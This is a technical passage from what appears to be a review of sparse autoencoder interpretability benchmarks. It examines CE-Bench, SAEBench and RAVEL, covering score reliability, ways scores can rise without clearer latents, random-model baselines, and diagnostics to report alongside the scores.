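The shares come from the appendix. The main text gives somewhat different shares, such as 11 per cent for SAE type on Apertus, but the order of importance is similar. Detection was still the most stable of the four methods. Repeated draws gave ICCs slightly below zero for simulation, in which the judge predicts activation strength.

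A low ICC between corpora isn't always a fault, because a latent for programming may be easy to describe on code and hardly active on Wikipedia. This explanation doesn't apply to the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general web text. When latents were ranked by simulation score, the top ten on the Pile and the top ten on C4 overlapped less than chance would predict.

These results are a bigger problem for picking single latents than for comparing whole SAEs. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four corpora, and between 0.611 and 0.629 across the five draws. SAEBench averages the scores of 1,000 latents, which removes most of the random noise. If each latent's score varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average would vary by only 0.003, close to the 0.004 that Chanin measured over five runs.

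All 48 validation SAEs also went through the same procedure, so a change that raised or lowered every score by the same amount would not change the ranking. But the scores may be close together. Van der Ben and colleagues found mostly small differences between SAE types, and which type scored higher depended on the scoring method. The largest difference on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, between Matryoshka and standard SAEs scored by simulation. The same two types differed by 0.01 when scored by fuzzing, another of the four methods. These results are a reason to doubt that top-k and p-anneal SAEs are the most interpretable in general.

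Close scores also limit the agreement any benchmark can reach. If two SAEs have true scores 0.005 apart and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.004, SAEBench will put them in the wrong order about 19 per cent of the time. Even a perfect measure of interpretability would then disagree with SAEBench on some pairs. Scoring the 48 SAEs twice with SAEBench, preferably on two corpora, would show how consistent its rankings are. 77.30 per cent agreement would be excellent if the two SAEBench rankings agreed on 80 per cent of pairs, but much less impressive if they agreed on 97 per cent.

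#### Good scores without the description

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether scores are consistent but did not test whether they measure the right thing. Chen asked how well a rule could perform without using the description.

He used 1,001 scoring runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random latents of a GPT-2 SAE. These runs used fuzzing, in which the judge sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Each passage was 17 tokens long, and in 91.3 per cent of the passages that activated the latent, the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the passages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on active and silent passages, so chance is 0.5.

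Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from what he believed was the right version of the code. If the marks on silent passages were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, which is no longer clearly better than the judges. A second rule, which uses only the number of marks and not their positions, scored 0.969.

Chen found a similar problem in a set of simulation scores that OpenAI published for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The files list the five most strongly activating passages for each neuron first. Predicting activity on those five and none on the rest gave a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, while GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions reached 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this shortcut.

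The judges on Neuronpedia showed little sign of using the position shortcut either. On the rare active passages where the middle token had no mark, three judges correctly answered "yes" 9, 9 and 10 times out of 11. Chen also compared the scores of 49 latents on the stored passages with their scores on natural text cut at random points, using one commercial model as the scorer. The scores were lower on natural text, but the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.73, and he could not show that the shortcut had changed the order.

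The rules about marks don't apply to SAEBench, because its judge receives passages without marks. So Chen's results don't show that Gulko and colleagues validated CE-Bench against a faulty ranking. But Chen's proposed standard does apply to SAEBench. Under that standard, a score is evidence about a description only if it beats every rule that ignores the description and drops sharply when the judge receives another latent's description.

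The relevant baseline for SAEBench is answering "none" every time. Its score currently depends on how often a latent fires, but under balanced accuracy it would be 50 per cent for every latent. Anyone with the judge's stored answers could recalculate the 48 scores using balanced accuracy, without querying the judge again, and see how much of the agreement with CE-Bench remains.

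## How a score can rise without better interpretability

An SAE's CE-Bench score can rise in at least six ways without its latents becoming easier to understand. Some follow from the formulas alone, while others depend on how SAEs behave in practice. Researchers have observed much of that behaviour, though not with CE-Bench. Gulko and colleagues don't report changing an SAE in a way that doesn't improve it and then rescoring it, so most of the score changes below are calculated rather than measured.

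### Rescaling the latents

Multiplying every latent's value by 10 and dividing every decoder direction by 10 leaves the reconstruction unchanged. In the toy case from the first section, where x = (3, 4), the active latent had the value 5 and the direction (0.6, 0.8). With the value 50 and the direction (0.06, 0.08), it still rebuilds (3, 4) and fires on the same tokens. But C and I both grow tenfold unless they are normalised. On the "computer" pair, C + I would go from 305 to 3,052. If S is L0, it would not change.

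The usual safeguard is to fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. According to *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers adopted this rule to stop training from lowering the L1 penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. The rule also prevents training from enlarging the latents and shortening the directions, which would raise C and I. It ties the size of the latents to the size of the model's activations, because when the active directions are nearly at right angles, the squared latent values sum to roughly the squared length of the reconstruction.

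Not every SAE follows this rule. In a forum comment, Rajamanoharan, first author of the gated SAE paper, discusses a newer penalty from the AI company Anthropic that weights each latent by the length of its decoder direction, so training no longer needs to fix that length. But a value of 50 with a direction of length 0.1 gets the same penalty as a value of 5 with a direction of length 1, so the loss no longer determines the scale of the latents' values. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a design with the opposite problem. Every latent lies between 0 and 1, so C could never exceed 1 and I could never exceed 2. With an L0 of 100 and α = 0.25, the combined score could be at most −22, however interpretable the latents were.

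Gulko and colleagues don't state which convention their 93 SAEs follow. Multiplying each latent by the length of its decoder direction before scoring would remove the difference, but normalising the finished scores across SAEs would not. If three SAEs have a C of 100, 90 and 80, min-max normalisation gives 1, 0.5 and 0. If rescaling raises the lowest score from 80 to 800, that SAE gets 1 and the others get 0.01 and 0.

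Rescaling can raise the score because CE-Bench never uses the decoder. For his audit of SAEBench, Chanin built a control by shuffling the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that the latents add the wrong directions to the reconstruction. CE-Bench would give the shuffled SAE the same score as the original. Shuffling is easy to detect because it ruins the reconstruction. Rescaling can be recognized when C and I change by the same factor while L0 and the reconstruction stay the same.

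### Adding more latents

The maximum of a set of random numbers tends to increase with the size of the set. Suppose each latent's difference between the two stories is pure noise, drawn independently from the same distribution. The table gives the expected maximum for three distributions: the absolute value of a standard normal variable, an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and a power law in which a value is one-eighth as likely to exceed 2x as to exceed x.

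| Number of latents | Bell curve | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3.8 | 8.9 | 21 |
| 16,000 | 4.1 | 10.3 | 34 |
| 65,000 | 4.4 | 11.7 | 54 |

Increasing the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000 raises the maximum by 17 per cent for the bell curve, 31 per cent for the exponential and 153 per cent for the power law, even though none of these latents means anything.

The effect is probably smaller in real SAEs, because most latents never fire on a given story and so contribute a difference of zero. At an L0 of 100, a 113-token story produces about 11,300 activations regardless of SAE width. If 1,000 different latents fire in the narrow SAE and 2,000 in the wide one, the exponential maximum rises only from 7.5 to 8.2, or 9 per cent.

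This weakens the finding by Gulko and colleagues that SAEs with 65,000 latents have the highest C and I. Noise would also raise both scores, and their paper gives no baseline for judging the size of the increase. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about sparse probing: among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

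An average over latents doesn't have this problem. Huben and colleagues found that average interpretability scores were about the same for SAEs of different widths on Pythia-70M. The averaged scores in SAEBench do rise with width on Gemma-2-2B, so wide SAEs may really be more readable there, but C and I add little to that evidence. If noise explains the rise in C, C should grow with width just as fast when both stories come from the same side of the contrast.

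### One strong latent per story pair

Because of max pooling, an SAE can get a high C with only one responsive latent for each story pair. Suppose SAE A has 16,000 readable latents. SAE B has 1,000 readable latents, one for each subject, and 15,000 that fire on arbitrary text. If the largest change on every pair is 3.0 in both SAEs and comes from a readable latent, both get a C of 3.0.

The automated interpretability score would be higher for A than for B, because a random sample of 1,000 latents from B would contain only about 62 readable ones. If readable latents score 0.90 and arbitrary ones score 0.71, A averages 0.90 and B averages 0.72. A judge can get 0.71 by always answering "none".

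On CE-Bench, any wide SAE is partly like B. The story pairs have at most 10,000 different winners, so in an SAE with 65,000 latents, at least 55,000 have no effect on C or I. The real number is probably higher, because the five pairs on a subject will often share a winner. To test whether an SAE is like B, one can compare its winners with a random sample of its live latents. In B, the winners would be easy to describe and most of the sampled latents would not.

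### Switching latents off

If S is L0, the penalty shrinks with every latent the SAE stops using. C and I do not necessarily fall, because the SAE tends to drop its weakest latents first and neither score measures reconstruction.

Suppose a token's activations are the sum of 100 latents at right angles to each other, one with the value 10 and 99 with the value 1. Their total energy, the sum of their squares, is 199. A top-k SAE with k = 100 reconstructs the token perfectly and receives a penalty of 25. With k = 20, the SAE keeps 119 of the 199, or about 60 per cent, and the penalty drops to 5. If the strong latent determines both C and I, the combined score rises by 20 points even though the reconstruction is missing about 40 per cent of the energy.

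The loss of fidelity is well established. One commenter on *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* reports that even a factor of two in L0 makes a very large difference to reconstruction. The gain in score is less certain because this calculation keeps the latents the same, whereas retraining an SAE at a lower L0 would change them and could raise or lower C and I.

Lower L0 targets can also produce better latents, up to a point. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) tested how well single latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs detect the first letter of a word. Latents in very sparse SAEs missed many words they should have fired on, while latents in dense SAEs fired on many words they shouldn't have. The best balance was at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50 to 100 in later layers. The paper warns against treating these values as optimal, because the results vary from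 letter to letter. CE-Bench's penalty favours going below the best L0, whatever it is. If the combined score rises while C + I stays flat and explained variance falls, that is a sign that L0 has gone too low.

### Absorption and splitting

Chanin and colleagues found that feature absorption explains many of the cases where a latent misses a word it should detect. Because "short" starts with S, a correct SAE has to activate two latents for it, a general one for "starts with S" and a narrow one for the word itself. But an SAE can use just one by adding the "starts with S" direction to the narrow latent and leaving the general latent off. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the general latent now fires on words that start with S except for "short".

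Training favours absorption because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the two features are the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a strength of 1. With correct latents, both have the value 1 on "short", so the L1 penalty is 2. The absorbing latent has the unit-length direction (0.71, 0.71) and rebuilds (1, 1) with a value of 1.41. The L1 penalty is then 1.41, and one latent is active instead of two.

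Absorption can also raise the CE-Bench score. If "short" makes up a tenth of the tokens in one story and never occurs in the other, the narrow latent's difference grows from 0.10 to 0.14, and S falls slightly. The general latent's failure to fire on "short" doesn't lower the score unless that latent would otherwise have been the largest.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with artificial activations made from four features at right angles to each other. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents learned them perfectly. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the specific feature's latent absorbed the general feature's direction, and the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

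They found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents. Latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S but is silent on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085 is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 is, but it fires about five times as strongly (presumably compared with latent 6510 on other words), so it contributes about as much of that direction. Switching off latent 1085 greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter, but it had little effect after they removed the latent's "starts with S" component.

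A latent that fires five times as strongly is more likely to supply the maximum. Absorption probably explains only part of this extra strength, since it adds 41 per cent in the calculation above, and the latent also carries other information about the word.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. CE-Bench gives higher scores to wider and sparser SAEs. The absorption measure used by Chanin and colleagues probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent clearly activates in its place. However, they tested only spelling, and the measure doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B.

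Feature splitting is less harmful. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a lower-case "l" and an upper-case "L", where a smaller SAE might have a single latent for both. They don't consider this a problem in itself, because both latents are easy to identify. But splitting can raise I. A latent that totals 10 on 40 per cent of the subjects and 0 on the rest averages 4, so it departs from its average by 6 where it is active. If 40 narrow latents divide those subjects equally and respond just as strongly, each averages 0.1 and departs by 9.9. I rises by 65 per cent, although the SAE responds to the same subjects.

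This can make an SAE more or less readable, depending on what someone wants to find. Absorption is more clearly a defect, and the sign of it is a rise in C and I while SAEBench's absorption metric gets worse.

### Words and tone

A latent that detects only the wording or tone of the stories can determine the score. The "computer" pair has enough negating words for this to happen, with two among the 113 words of the first story and eight among the 91 of the second. Suppose that each word is one token and that a latent for negation has the value 100 on every negating word and 0 on all others. Its average is 1.8 in the first story and 8.8 in the second, a difference of 7.0. A latent of the same strength for the word "computer" fires twice in the first story and never in the second, so its averages differ by only 1.8.

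Gulko and colleagues don't report which latents win across the dataset, so we don't know how often this happens. It is plausible because Ma and colleagues found cue-word latents in reasoning texts. The signs are winning latents that fire on only one or two words, or that win on many unrelated subjects.

Latents like this can be very easy to describe. The SAEBench results suggested that SAEs can find them even in an untrained Pythia-1B.

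### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this more broadly, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained top-k SAEs with k = 32 on the trained models and on three kinds of random model. The first kind was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They also replaced the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, in one of these two kinds and kept them in the other.

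In the control, the trained model received new random numbers for every token, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described 100 latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

In many settings, the SAEs for random models scored about as well as those for trained models, while the control was near chance. The gap was wider for the smallest models. Explained variance was often similar too, but loss recovered can't be compared because a random model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

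The latents of the trained and random models differed in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the latents became more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise with depth. They don't treat entropy as a direct measure of abstraction. They also allow that the SAEs may be describing the random models correctly, since even a random network does some simple computation on its input.

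Several replies in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accept the result but blame the evaluation method. One points out that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, and that all three latents sampled in the paper's appendix from the random models were of this kind. The thread also quotes an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues, who trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token latents but could make little sense of the others.

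These replies support SAEs more than they support the metrics. They suggest that a person who looked at the latents could tell trained models from random ones, which makes it a more serious problem that the average score often doesn't distinguish them. Heap and colleagues themselves say that some latents in trained models clearly come from learned computation. They also cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more structure from trained models than from random ones.

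### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
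- In the frozen encoder, the encoder's weights are random and stay fixed, while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.

Each version was trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives results, averaged over three random seeds, for batch-top-k SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
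|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The automated interpretability scores come from 200 latents per SAE in a single run. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.88. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its latents above 0.7. Half of the test passages activated the latent, so always answering "none" would score 0.50 here, compared with 0.71 in SAEBench.

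Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each metric, but no single baseline in the table comes close to the fully trained SAEs on every metric. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With only three seeds per version, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences.

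The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, a random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a feature would almost never lie within the permitted range of any latent, so an exact match is practically impossible, but a latent could still learn a large part of the feature. When they tightened the cosine limit to 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.691, sparse probing to 0.637 and RAVEL to 0.681.

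An SAE can score nearly as high on RAVEL as a fully trained one even when it fails on other measures. On Llama-3-8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder had an explained variance of 0.000 and performed at chance on sparse probing, but it scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

The researchers also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE all reached an explained variance of about 0.71. But the top-k SAE recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones.

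One objection to the frozen baselines is that an SAE may represent a concept with a group of latents, so tests of single latents could miss what it has learned. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and edit latents one at a time, and that even with five latents, fully trained SAEs beat the best baseline by only 3 to 8 per cent. However, in five of their six comparisons the gap was larger with five latents than with one, which gives the objection some support. They describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general.

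### What this implies for C and I

Neither study computed C or I, so any conclusion about CE-Bench is an inference. For a language model with random weights, C would probably stay well above zero, because a latent that responds to a single word separates two stories whenever the word occurs in only one of them. Raw scores for trained and random models would also be hard to compare, since random weights can change the size of the activations.

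CE-Bench is unlikely to detect a frozen decoder reliably, because the encoder can still learn and the contrastive and independence scores depend only on the encoder's output.

A frozen random encoder might be easier to detect. Let D be the length of the difference between the two stories' average activations. If we ignore the offsets and thresholds, a latent whose encoder weights have length 1 and point exactly along this difference would change by D. A latent with random weights of the same length would typically change by about D/48, because the activations have 2,304 dimensions and the square root of 2,304 is 48. The largest change among 73,728 such latents would be about 4.5 times that, or 9 per cent of D. By this estimate, a random encoder would get less than a tenth of the best possible C, whereas on sparse probing it scored 0.638, compared with 0.721 for the trained SAE. The real gap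 in C could be much smaller, because trained latents seldom line up exactly with the difference between two stories and the thresholds could change the averages considerably.

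## Diagnostics to report beside the score

Most factors that raise a CE-Bench score without improving the latents also change something else researchers can measure. The procedure below starts with the checks that take the least work, so a researcher can stop early if one of them explains an SAE's lead.

| Step | What to report | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, I and S separately | A lead that comes only from the sparsity penalty |
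| 2 | Scores at the same L0, width and activation scale | Rescaled latents, and the higher maximum that extra latents produce by chance |
| 3 | Explained variance, loss recovered and dead latents | An SAE that gains by leaving information out |
| 4 | How scores vary over latents, how often each latent wins, and near-duplicates | One latent for tone or negation that decides most story pairs |
| 5 | Scores for a random SAE and for control pairs | Differences that any encoder or any rewriting would produce |
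| 6 | Results for several training seeds | A lucky training run |
| 7 | A causal test, such as RAVEL | Latents that detect a concept but don't control it |
| 8 | A readability test that needs no descriptions | Readable winners in an SAE whose other latents make no sense |

Zhang and Wang (2026) give a reason for several of these steps in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They argue that researchers keep adding SAE metrics without first saying what the latents are for, and they propose that latents should be the basic units of an explanation. They consider tokens bad units because one token plays too many roles at once. In a syllogism, for example, "Socrates" is a name, the subject of a premise and a logical variable. Ideally, they say, latents and concepts would match one to one.

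Five requirements follow from this: no duplicate latents, no missing concepts, no latents that mix concepts, no dead latents, and few active latents per token, because an explanation with a thousand terms is unreadable. CE-Bench accounts for the number of active latents through S. The C and I scores give a little information about whether latents mix concepts, but the formula does not detect duplicates, missing concepts or dead latents.

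### What one run already shows

Steps 1 to 4 need little beyond the output of a CE-Bench run. Anyone with the separate values of C, I and S can recompute the ranking with a different α, as in the earlier example of SAEs P and Q.

For step 2, the SAEs should have the same width and L0. If no two share an L0, one can plot C + I against L0 for each design and compare the curves at the same L0. The correction for decoder length described earlier puts SAEs for the same layer on one scale. To compare across layers or models, one can also divide each score by the average length of the model's activations at that layer. If that average is 200, a C of 50 becomes 0.25.

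Fidelity is the least noisy of the diagnostics. When Chanin compared SAEs at many stages of training, reconstruction error separated them more clearly than any other metric. But good fidelity doesn't prove that the latents are good. Researchers see a disconnect between reconstruction and latent quality in real language models, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same disconnect in the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*. Poor fidelity is a warning, especially alongside a low L0 or many dead latents.

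For step 4, Gulko and colleagues already draw the right plots, showing for every story pair how C and I are distributed over the latents, with a scatter plot of one against the other. But 5,000 sets of plots are too many to read, so a report also needs a summary. One option is the effective number of winners, 1 / Σp², where p is the share of story pairs that a latent wins. If 1,000 latents win five pairs each, the effective number is 1,000. If one latent wins half the pairs and 2,500 others win one each, it is about 4.

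#### The strongest latents are slightly worse

Zhang and Wang have evidence that the strongest latents deserve special attention. They defined a latent's dominance on a token as its share of the total activation, so if three latents have the values 8, 1 and 1, the first has a dominance of 0.8. They averaged each latent's dominance over many tokens and divided each SAE's latents into four equal groups by this average. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs.

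Each latent's score came from a judge that was given its description and three passages, on which the latent was weakly, moderately and strongly active. The judge had to order the passages by how active the latent was, which a random guess gets right one time in six. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8 per cent on average and the rest 64.1 per cent. The gap is small but statistically significant, and 65 per cent of SAEs showed it. By SAE type, it was significant for five of seven, all except gated and JumpReLU.

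Dominant latents also had more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as near-duplicates if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Latents in the most dominant quarter typically had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

Both results matter for CE-Bench because a latent needs a large average activation to win, so many winners probably come from the dominant group. The sparsity penalty may make this worse, since lower L0 went with higher dominance in 17 of 18 combinations of SAE type and width for GPT-2. However, dominance measures a latent's share of the SAE's activity, not its influence on what the language model does next.

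Some near-duplicates also rarely fire together, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "its" and "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample, but only seven times together. Their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the score of the same next token by about the same amount. If one story used "the" a lot and the other used possessives, C could show a large change even though the SAE was adding nearly the same direction in both.

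### Baselines and repeated training

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless SAE would get. Chanin tested two useless SAEs, both based on a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents. One has shuffled decoder directions, and the other has random weights and thresholds that give it the same L0 as the original.

| SAE | Automated interpretability | Sparse probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
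| Trained | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

Someone who saw only the 0.744 might think the random SAE was weak but working. Automated interpretability and sparse probing don't detect the shuffled decoder, and CE-Bench wouldn't either, but RAVEL does.

A CE-Bench report should therefore give C and I for a random SAE with the same width, L0 and activation scale as the evaluated SAE, and C for the same-side control pairs described earlier.

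The training seed is a separate source of random variation, because retraining the same design from a new random start gives a different SAE. Chanin cites earlier work in which two such SAEs shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

He measured the effect on SAEBench with four closely related Matryoshka designs, each trained from three seeds. For sparse probing with one latent, design explained 5 per cent of the variance in scores, the training seed explained 71 per cent, and variation between stages of training accounted for the rest. For automated interpretability, design explained 16 per cent. On nine of the 34 scores he examined, the best design was different for each of the three seeds, although he notes that chance alone could easily produce that many.

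### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

These experiments are part of Chanin's audit, which helps in choosing metrics to report beside CE-Bench. He examined automated interpretability, RAVEL, two versions of sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR). His criteria were that a good metric should give the same SAE the same score on every run, rise as training proceeds, separate SAEs by more than its own noise, give consistent results when minor settings change, and track true quality wherever that is known.

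#### Reseeding

Chanin ran every metric five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 3.93 × s before the difference is reliable at the 95 per cent level. The factor is 2.78 × √2, where 2.78 is the 95 per cent multiplier when s is estimated from only five runs, and √2 accounts for noise in both scores. For automated interpretability, the required difference is 0.016.

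TPP did worst. It measures how much more an edit harms the detector for one class than the detectors for related classes. With the usual ten latents switched off, the average score was 0.025, and the threshold for a reliable difference was about 0.04, larger than the score itself.

#### Training trajectories

Chanin then trained two batch-top-k and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points along the way. Most metrics rose during training, but TPP measured with 50 or more latents switched off fell for all four SAEs. SCR, which tests whether switching off some latents stops a classifier from relying on an unwanted cue, fell for both batch-top-k SAEs even at its usual setting of ten latents. Taken at face value, these declines would mean training made the SAEs worse.

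He also divided the spread between the four SAEs by the jitter between neighbouring checkpoints. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error and 1.8 for automated interpretability. A ratio near 1 means that choosing between two SAEs by their scores at a single checkpoint is close to random.

The metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 across these four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 across the four similar Matryoshka designs. Even the one-latent and ten-latent versions of sparse probing had a correlation of −0.4. Each ranking contains only four SAEs, so a single correlation means little, but the averages cover many pairs of metrics. Researchers mostly want to compare similar SAEs, where the rankings agreed less.

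#### Synthetic SAEs with known features

A metric can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin used *SynthSAEBench*, where the features are known. Two-thirds of its 16,384 features form 128 trees, where a feature can fire only if its parent fires and none of its siblings do. The rest fire independently, and some features fire much more often than others.

He trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five types at seven levels of L0. Each had 4,096 latents, enough for roughly the 4,096 most common features. He also built a perfect SAE from the true directions and activations of those features. As his main measure of quality, he paired each latent with a true feature and averaged the cosine between their directions. He also measured whether latents fire at the right times.

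Sparse probing tracked the first measure well. For features that the SAEs had the capacity to learn, rank correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. However, probing accuracy saturates. With 16 latents, nearly all trained SAEs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on single features, though their average cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

At its usual setting, TPP had a correlation of −0.03 with true quality. Its correlation was higher (0.42) on features that the SAEs had no room for. SCR did better, at 0.65, but it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents switched off, its correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores. In variants of the artificial data with different firing rates or activation strengths, SCR's correlation at the usual setting ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each variant had only five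 trained SAEs.

| Metric | Smallest reliable difference | Spread between SAEs ÷ jitter | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.004 | 5.4 to 6.6 | No result |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.035 | 4.2 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| RAVEL | 0.004 | 2.6 | Needs a real model |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | 1.8 | Needs real text |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.031 | 3.5 to 3.9 | 0.65 |
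| TPP, 10 latents | about 0.04 | 1.1 to 1.6 | −0.03 |

Chanin recommends against SCR and TPP and considers sparse probing over 113 datasets the most reliable metric he tested. Even with that version, he had difficulty distinguishing the similar Matryoshka designs. His results on training and on true quality come from one language model and one family of artificial data, and he says that passing every test doesn't prove a metric is correct on real models.

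### Auditing CE-Bench in the same way

The audit did not cover CE-Bench, but all three tests would work on it with small changes.

CE-Bench would pass the reseeding test perfectly because nothing in the calculation is random, but that doesn't show that its scores are valid. The average value of latent number 7 is also perfectly repeatable, but it isn't a sensible way to rank SAEs. Chanin makes the same point about arbitrary functions of the latents. A more useful test would vary the subjects, which CE-Bench holds fixed. One could draw 1,000 subjects at random with replacement, keep each subject's five story pairs together, recompute the scores, and repeat this a few hundred times. If two SAEs often swap places, their ranking depends on the choice of subjects. The second set of stories suggested earlier would be a harder test.

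To track the scores over training, one would save the SAE at regular intervals and plot C, I and S separately. In a standard or JumpReLU SAE, L0 may fall during training, which could shrink the penalty and raise the combined score even if C and I don't improve. In a top-k SAE, L0 stays fixed, so any rise has to come from C or I. A good metric would have to rise over training, but a rise wouldn't be enough to show that the metric is good, because the latents' values might just have grown.

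The synthetic test matters most. Automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, but C and I need only two lists of activations, which the family trees in *SynthSAEBench* could supply. Each "story" could be a hundred activations in which a parent feature, representing the subject, is always present. One child feature, such as "fast", would fire throughout the first story, and its sibling, such as "slow", throughout the second. The two stories would then differ in one known attribute, unlike GPT-4.1's stories.

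CE-Bench should rank the perfect SAE first, but it might not. Mixing features can raise C and lower S, as in the earlier two-feature example, so an SAE with mixed latents could outscore the perfect one. CE-Bench would then have the same fault as SCR.

### Latents that change what the model does

CE-Bench measures only how latents respond to text. RAVEL also tests whether latents affect the model's output. It uses entities with several recorded attributes, such as cities with a country, a language and a continent. The evaluators find latents linked to one attribute, say the country. They copy the values of those latents from a passage about Tokyo into a passage about Paris, and then ask the model about Paris. The cause score measures how often the model's answer for the country changes to Japan, and the isolation score measures how often its answers for the other attributes stay the same.

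The overall score appears to be the average of cause and isolation, which fits Chanin's figures (0.676 for cause, 0.736 for isolation and 0.706 overall). Between runs, cause and isolation each varied by almost 0.02, but their average varied by only 0.001, so a run that changed more countries must also have disturbed more of the other attributes. Chanin found cause and isolation unreliable by themselves, so the overall score is the one to report.

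RAVEL covers only facts about entities, and SAEBench's version works only for Gemma-2-2B. An SAE with a random decoder also scored fairly high on RAVEL in experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, so a good RAVEL score needs support from other tests.

#### Does readability predict usefulness?

A causal test would matter less if readable latents were reliably useful. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are useful for steering. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activations to push the model towards a concept. They trained 90 SAEs of five types at six levels of L0, on three language models, and measured readability with SAEBench's automated interpretability score.

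For steering, a judge gave each of the model's answers three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single low rating reduces it sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 gives 0.

Over all 90 SAEs, Kendall's tau between the readability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, the more readable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. Among SAEs with similar L0, the average tau fell to 0.17 and its interval included zero. Tau was highest at an L0 of about 50 (0.54) and slightly negative at about 520 (−0.22), though each level had only 15 SAEs.

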